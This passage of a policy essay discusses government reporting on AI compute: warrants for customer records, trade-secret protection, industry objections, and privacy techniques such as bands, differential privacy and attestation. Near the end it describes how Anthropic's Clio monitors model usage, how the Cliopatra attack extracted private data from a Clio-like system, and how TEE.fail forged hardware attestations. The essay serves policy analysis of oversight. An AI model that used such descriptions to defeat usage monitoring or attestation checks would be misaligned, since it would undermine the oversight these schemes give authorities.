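The law should require a warrant for content, based on evidence about a particular customer. For a search across many customers, the law could adapt the stages used in *Chatrie* and require a judge to approve each one. In the earlier example, 200 customers were running models heavily on Saturday night. The provider could first send their records under code numbers, and the agency could compare the records with the hospitals' logs. If three customers looked suspicious, a judge could decide whether the provider should name them, and the other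 197 would stay anonymous.

The agency should eventually tell people that it has obtained their names. Telling them at once could let an attacker delete evidence, so a judge might allow a delay of 90 days and require fresh reasons for any extension. The Stored Communications Act doesn't require the government to notify customers when it obtains records other than the content of their communications, so a new law would have to add this duty. If the journalist were one of the three, she could challenge the search in court and warn her source once she was notified.

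## How can firms' trade secrets be protected without making the reports useless?

The company that rented chips to the journalist has secrets of its own, and so do its larger customers. If one of them is training a new model, a competitor who saw its usage records could estimate the model's cost and release date. An authority that collected such records from every provider would hold information that many companies and foreign governments would want.

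### What a competitor or spy could learn

The US proposal of September 2024 covered companies' plans for the next six months as well as their current work. The Department of Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" in its notice in the Federal Register (2024).

Suppose a developer reports that it has booked 35,000 H100s for 90 days, starting in January. That is 75.6 million chip-hours, or about $151 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. A competitor who saw the report could hurry to launch its own model in March. Once the developer's model came out, the competitor could compare that model's test scores with the compute used and estimate how efficient the developer's methods were.

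| Information | Value to a competitor | Value to a spy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and size of a training run | When to expect the model, and its rough cost | When there will be new weights to steal |
| Location of chips | Where the company is expanding | Which building to break into or sabotage |
| Customer list | Whom to approach with a lower price | Which companies depend on the same provider |
| Demand for inference | Rough revenue, before the company publishes its results | How heavily an industry relies on one model |
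| Utilisation and cost | How low the company could set its prices | Whether its engineering methods are worth stealing |

Some of these secrets could leak before a report reached the government. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, points out that resellers guard their customer lists closely. It argues that resellers would suffer significant commercial harm if a rule made them share those lists with the supplier whose servers they resell.

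### Reporting on a rival

A journalist at Semafor raised a related objection in 2023, while the White House was still drafting Biden's order. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also rented out chips through its cloud service, Azure. If a start-up rented those chips to build a competitor to ChatGPT, Microsoft would have to report the start-up to the government.

Microsoft bills the start-up for the rental, so it would learn nothing new by reporting the chip-hours and dates. But if the form also asked about the start-up's owners, its plans or the purpose of its model, Microsoft would have to collect information that the start-up has good reason to keep from it, because Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI. And if Microsoft had to decide which customers looked suspicious, it could use a report to make trouble for a rival.

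The problem extends beyond Microsoft. Heim and colleagues note that Anthropic had similar ties to Amazon and Google, and that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were looking into such relationships. The researchers expected reporting to have little effect on competition because it would involve only the largest providers and customers. But the largest providers are also the most likely to compete with their customers, so this is only partly reassuring.

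A fixed threshold would remove most of the provider's discretion. Customers could send answers about their plans directly to the authority, so the provider would only confirm the chips and dates. Providers should also have to report their own in-house computing on the same form. Otherwise, the authority would know more about a start-up customer than about a provider that has invested in OpenAI.

### American trade-secret law

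US law protects business information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training schedule could easily qualify. The owner can sue a competitor that steals the schedule, but generally can't refuse a lawful government demand for it.

The law limits what officials can do with the information once firms have reported it. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The September 2024 proposal also relied on a confidentiality rule in the Defense Production Act that prohibits disclosure unless the president decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national defence.

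Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) by ruling that a company doesn't have to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information is confidential at least when the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Compute reports would probably pass that test, except for facts that companies have already announced, such as the size of a new cluster.

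A government that breaks a promise to keep a firm's data secret could have to compensate the firm. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell pesticides. The law let the agency disclose some of this data and use it when assessing competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Monsanto could have a claim over data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not over later data, because by then Congress had changed the law and Monsanto knew how the agency might use what it submitted.

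A compute-reporting law should therefore state from the start who can see the reports and for what purpose. If it promised complete secrecy, the government might have to pay compensation for using a report to warn hospitals. Clear terms may not be enough to protect the government, though, because a compute provider would have to report to stay in business, whereas Monsanto submitted its data in return for permission to sell a product. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the manufacturers knew the terms in advance. A law that kept reports inside the government would be easier to defend in court.

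### The EU's confidentiality duty

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They can request only the data they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. Deletion protects companies, but it could also leave investigators with no data to search if someone discovers a harmful use years later.

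Some information will still become public. The Commission must publish a list of models that pose systemic risk, and readers may infer that a model on the list took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The Commission can refuse a request for documents if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, but the EU's rules, unlike the American exemption, make an exception when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

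### Objections to the 2024 proposals

Most industry comments opposed the January 2024 proposal, which would have made US cloud firms check foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, argued that a provider normally sees only how much compute a customer uses and the type of infrastructure. Customers consider any further information about their models extremely sensitive, so SIIA expected some to move to foreign providers or to less secure machines of their own. It asked the department to limit reports to models that meet technical criteria a provider can see, which would be fairly close to a scheme based on usage records.

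i2Coalition went further and claimed that providers have no means of monitoring customers' workloads, and so can't know when a customer is training a model. This is hard to reconcile with the interviews by Heim and colleagues, in which providers said they often use technical readings to understand customers' workloads. i2Coalition may have been thinking of the customer's software or of smaller hosting companies.

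SIIA also estimated that the customer checks would cost US cloud infrastructure firms $2.5 billion a year. US banks spent about $25 billion on such checks in 2019, or roughly 5.2 per cent of their revenue, and SIIA applied that percentage to the cloud firms' revenue of $48.6 billion. The comparison is weak because it assumes that checking a cloud customer costs as much, relative to revenue, as checking a bank customer. It is even weaker for a scheme limited to a few very large customers.

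CCIA, a trade group, warned in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that reports on AI models would damage public trust in American cloud firms. It also feared that other governments would copy the customer checks and use them against dissidents and journalists. CCIA preferred programmes in which providers detect and stop abuse themselves. These might catch some attackers sooner than a report would, but the government would depend on what providers chose to tell it.

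Opposition also came from outside the trade groups. The Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy, argued in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that large stores of customer data would attract both government orders and hackers.

Even Microsoft, which had publicly supported customer checks in 2023, asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the rule (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

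The September proposal for quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners drew more complaints about workload and security. The department estimated that the reports would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, said this was too low because the reports would need input from engineers, testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast demand. It asked for annual reports instead. But even if the true figure were ten times the estimate, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees to do the work, a small expense for a company that can afford such a training run.

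The objections about security were stronger. Companies would have had to email their quarterly notices to the department. In its October comment, SIIA (2024) argued against emailing sensitive information about models, even in encrypted attachments, because someone who broke into the inbox might also find the password there. The worry was realistic, because Chinese hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email account in 2023. SIIA wanted the department to keep reports in an isolated system with strict access controls, and to collect only what national defence required. SIIA and the Chamber both raised the question of exempting the reports from public records requests.

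### Requests for more reporting

Other groups thought the September proposal asked for too little. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, Chaudhry (2024) called for a registry of large groups of chips. Data centres would report the type and number of their chips, chip makers their large sales, and developers the hardware they had used, so that officials could compare the three accounts. Chaudhry also wanted developers to submit raw results from safety tests, since an average can hide a rare but dangerous result.

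Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed regular interviews with developers' employees and a protected way for them to report concerns. It also wanted each company to fill in a short summary that non-experts could understand. People outside the company may not notice if a compute report is wrong or leaves out something important, and these ideas address that weakness.

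*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the think tank IAPS, suggests that the bureau receiving the reports should pass safety-critical information to other organisations, and perhaps become a clearing house for it. Sharing information more widely would make leaks more likely, but the bureau could leave commercial details out of its warnings. Hospitals can act on a warning that a new model is good at finding flaws in their software without knowing how many chips were used to train the model.

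The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agreed in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* that better data would help the government understand the industry, but it wanted performance to trigger a report instead of compute. It also noted that volunteers in several countries may develop an open-source model together, so it can be unclear who "owns" the weights and has to report.

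### Ways to disclose less

These groups disagreed mainly about how much detail the government should receive. Several techniques let an authority learn some facts from a record without receiving all of it.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands | One customer's exact figures | A range for each figure | Usable now |
| Aggregation | Many customers' figures | One total | Usable now |
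| Differential privacy | Many customers' figures, plus random noise | An approximate total | In use for official statistics |
| Provider-held records | Full usage records | Nothing until a lawful request | Usable now |
| Confidential computing | Code and data, inside protected hardware | A signed statement of which software ran | Two to three years for inference |
| Cryptographic proof | A model, a request and an answer | Proof that the model produced the answer | Five to ten years for large models |

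The last two estimates are from Ansari, who rates the techniques for commercial inference services but doesn't measure their cost. The first four techniques need only ordinary software, though there seem to be no published measurements of what they would cost in a compute-reporting scheme.

### One record, reported in bands

Suppose an invented company rents 8,000 H100s for 45 days and trains a model at 40 per cent utilisation. It uses 8.64 million chip-hours and about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider could replace its full record with a much vaguer report:

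| Field | Full record | Banded report |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, owners and contact details | A code number |
| Chips | 8,000 H100s | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Chip-hours | 8.64 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Total operations | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Utilisation | 40% | Left out |
| Dates | 3 March to 17 April | Ended in the second quarter |
| Location | A street address in Ohio | Midwestern United States |
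| Kind of work | Training, with the readings that support this | Training |
| Price | $2 per chip-hour | Left out |
| Network connections | Addresses and times | Left out |

An official can still answer some questions with this report, but not others:

| Official's question | Full record | Banded report |
|---|---|---|
| Did a customer use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations for training? | Yes, it answers this | Yes, because a band starts at the threshold |
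| Who was it? | Yes | No, unless the provider reveals the name behind the code |
| Roughly how many such customers does this provider have? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the run close to the threshold or far above it? | Yes | Only roughly |
| Did the provider calculate the total correctly? | Yes, at least from its own readings | No |
| Did the customer also rent chips elsewhere? | Yes, if officials can match the name with other providers' records | No, if each provider uses its own codes |
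| Which building needs better protection from spies? | Yes | No |
| Was the customer active on a particular Saturday night? | Yes | No |
| Did the customer do anything harmful? | No | No |

The bands must start and end at the legal thresholds. If the band for total operations had run from 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the official could not have answered even the first question.

Bands can also hide growth. If 20 customers each report 5 to 10 million chip-hours, their total could be from 100 to 200 million. Each could increase its use by half, from 6 to 9 million, without changing the reports.

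Competitors can combine several vague figures to work out a more precise one. Ten million H100-hours can supply at most 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the chip's 16-bit peak speed, so a competitor that knew the chip and number format could rule out most of the band from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>. If only one company in the Midwest is known to be training a large model, competitors can also identify it despite its code number.

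To learn who trains the largest models, it would make sense for the authority to collect each firm's verified name and accept ranges in the other fields. The authority could share a version without names more widely.

### Totals and random noise

If an authority only wants to know how quickly compute use is growing, providers can report the total across their customers instead of a separate figure for each one. This also avoids the uncertainty that comes from reporting in bands.

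Publishing only a total does little to protect individual companies when there are few of them. Suppose three customers in a region use 800,000, 150,000 and 50,000 chip-hours, and the authority publishes the total of one million. The second customer can subtract its own 150,000 and learn that the largest used at most 850,000, which is only 6 per cent above the true figure. Statistical agencies withhold totals this revealing, but AI computing is so concentrated in a few companies that an authority might have to withhold many of the figures people most want.

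Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one customer from a published figure. The publisher adds random noise, so that the chance of any particular result is almost the same whether or not that customer is in the data:

chance with the customer ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × chance without the customer

The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value means more noise and more privacy. With ε = 1, one customer's presence can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

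The noise has to be large enough to hide the most that any one customer could add to the total. To publish the number of customers that trained a large model, the authority would typically add or subtract about one, since each customer changes the count by one. A total of 40 might become 39 or 41. But if a customer can use up to 10 million chip-hours, the noise in a chip-hour total would average 10 million, which is an error of 2 per cent in a national total of 500 million and 33 per cent in a regional total of 30 million.

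Repeated reports also weaken the protection, because a reader can average out some of the noise. Four quarterly reports with ε = 1 can reveal as much as a single report with ε = 4. Differential privacy protects customers only from people who see just the published figure. If the authority adds the noise itself, a spy inside it can still read the original records.

### Records that stay with the provider

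The agency in the hospital case needs exact times and connections, which neither bands nor totals would provide. If providers kept the full records and released them only in response to a lawful request, the agency could still get this detail, and there would be no central store of every company's secrets for a spy to steal. Each provider's own store would still be a target, as the Global Network Initiative warned.

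The agency would have to trust that nobody had altered the records in the meantime, unless the provider sent it a hash of each day's records. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The provider would need to add a long random number to the records before calculating the hash. Otherwise, an official could work out the records by trying likely customers and chip-hours until one combination produced the same hash.

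Investigators who later obtain the records can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. A match shows that the provider hasn't changed the records since sending the hash, but not that they were accurate to begin with. Keeping records with the provider also gives officials no early warning, and it works badly when the company under investigation runs its own chips.

### Protected hardware

With confidential computing, the chip encrypts code and data wherever outsiders could reach them, and measures the software as it starts. It then signs a statement, called an attestation, containing that measurement. A customer could use the attestation to prove, for example, that it ran an approved program for measuring compute, without revealing its model.

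Competing providers could also use protected hardware to compare customers without seeing each other's customer lists. Each would send encrypted records to a shared program, which would add up each customer's use across providers and reveal only the customers whose total was above a threshold. The program would still need a reliable way to recognise the same company under different names.

Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, found that turning on confidential computing slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7 per cent and had almost no effect on the speed of larger models. The delay came mainly from moving data to and from the chip. These tests covered inference, so they don't show how much the protection would slow a training run on thousands of linked chips.

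The basic technology for confidential computing is already on sale. Ansari found that Google sells protected machines and that Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support it, but that none of the four companies in the study offered it through their services for running models. Ansari attributes the delay to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology.

An attestation shows which program ran, but not whether somebody used it to attack a hospital. It also doesn't cover chips that a company leaves out of the scheme. And the hardware can fail against someone with physical access to it, which a company that owns its chips has. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to spy on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys that let them forge attestations.

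### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Cryptographic proofs rely on mathematics rather than hardware. One kind, the zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An AI company would first publish a cryptographic commitment, which binds the company to one model without revealing the model. It could then attach to each answer a proof that this model produced it.

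These proofs are still very slow to produce for language models. *zkLLM* (2024) reports proving a single pass over about 2,000 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. A data-centre chip can normally complete that pass in less than a second. An agent that reads millions of tokens would need an impractical number of these proofs.

A compute report might need only a much simpler proof. A provider could commit to a customer's chip-hours and then prove that the number is below a threshold. Bulletproofs, a method from 2018, can do this with a proof of less than a kilobyte. The authority would learn only that the customer was below the threshold.

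The proof only concerns the number the provider entered, so it would still be valid if the provider entered 1,000 chip-hours when the true figure was 10 million. Someone would have to check the number against a meter, a bill or the customer's own records.

### Clio and its successors

None of these techniques tells an authority what people are using models for. Anthropic's system Clio, which it described in December 2024, gives an approximate answer without employees having to read individual conversations. It works in four steps:

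1. A model reads each conversation and writes down a few facts about it, such as the topic, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software groups similar conversations.
3. A model gives each group a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Clio removes groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the rest for anything that could identify a person.

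Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. When Anthropic used another model to look for private information, it found hardly any in Clio's final descriptions. Clio was also cheap to run, at roughly $50 per 100,000 conversations.

OpenAI used a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Software sorted about a million conversations into categories without anybody reading them. Researchers checked the software against people's labels for a small set of public conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the software scored 0.83 on whether a message was about work, but only 0.56 on its topic. An authority could therefore put more trust in broad categories than in narrow ones.

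Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. *Cliopatra* (2026) describes an attack on a Clio-like system in which researchers planted conversations designed to be grouped with a target's. When they knew the target's basic demographic details and one symptom, they could extract the target's medical history from the published descriptions in 39 per cent of cases. The medical conversations were artificial, but the attack shows that asking a model to remove private details is not enough to protect privacy.

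Google researchers had already proposed a more cautious design in *Urania* (2025), which uses differential privacy to form and describe the groups. In their tests, an attacker who tried to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data did little better than guessing. Stricter privacy settings produced less detailed summaries.

A model host could give an authority summaries like these along with its total inference compute. For example, officials would then know roughly how much people used its models for programming, and could compare that with the number of reported computer attacks. They probably wouldn't see the attacks themselves, because Clio removes small groups to protect privacy, and ten harmful users among 100,000 would be a very small group.

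Authorised safety staff at Anthropic can use a version that lets them trace a group of conversations back to its accounts. It helped them find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results, although the individual conversations looked harmless. The same method could help a host find attackers who divide their work among many accounts, but not those who run their own model on rented chips.
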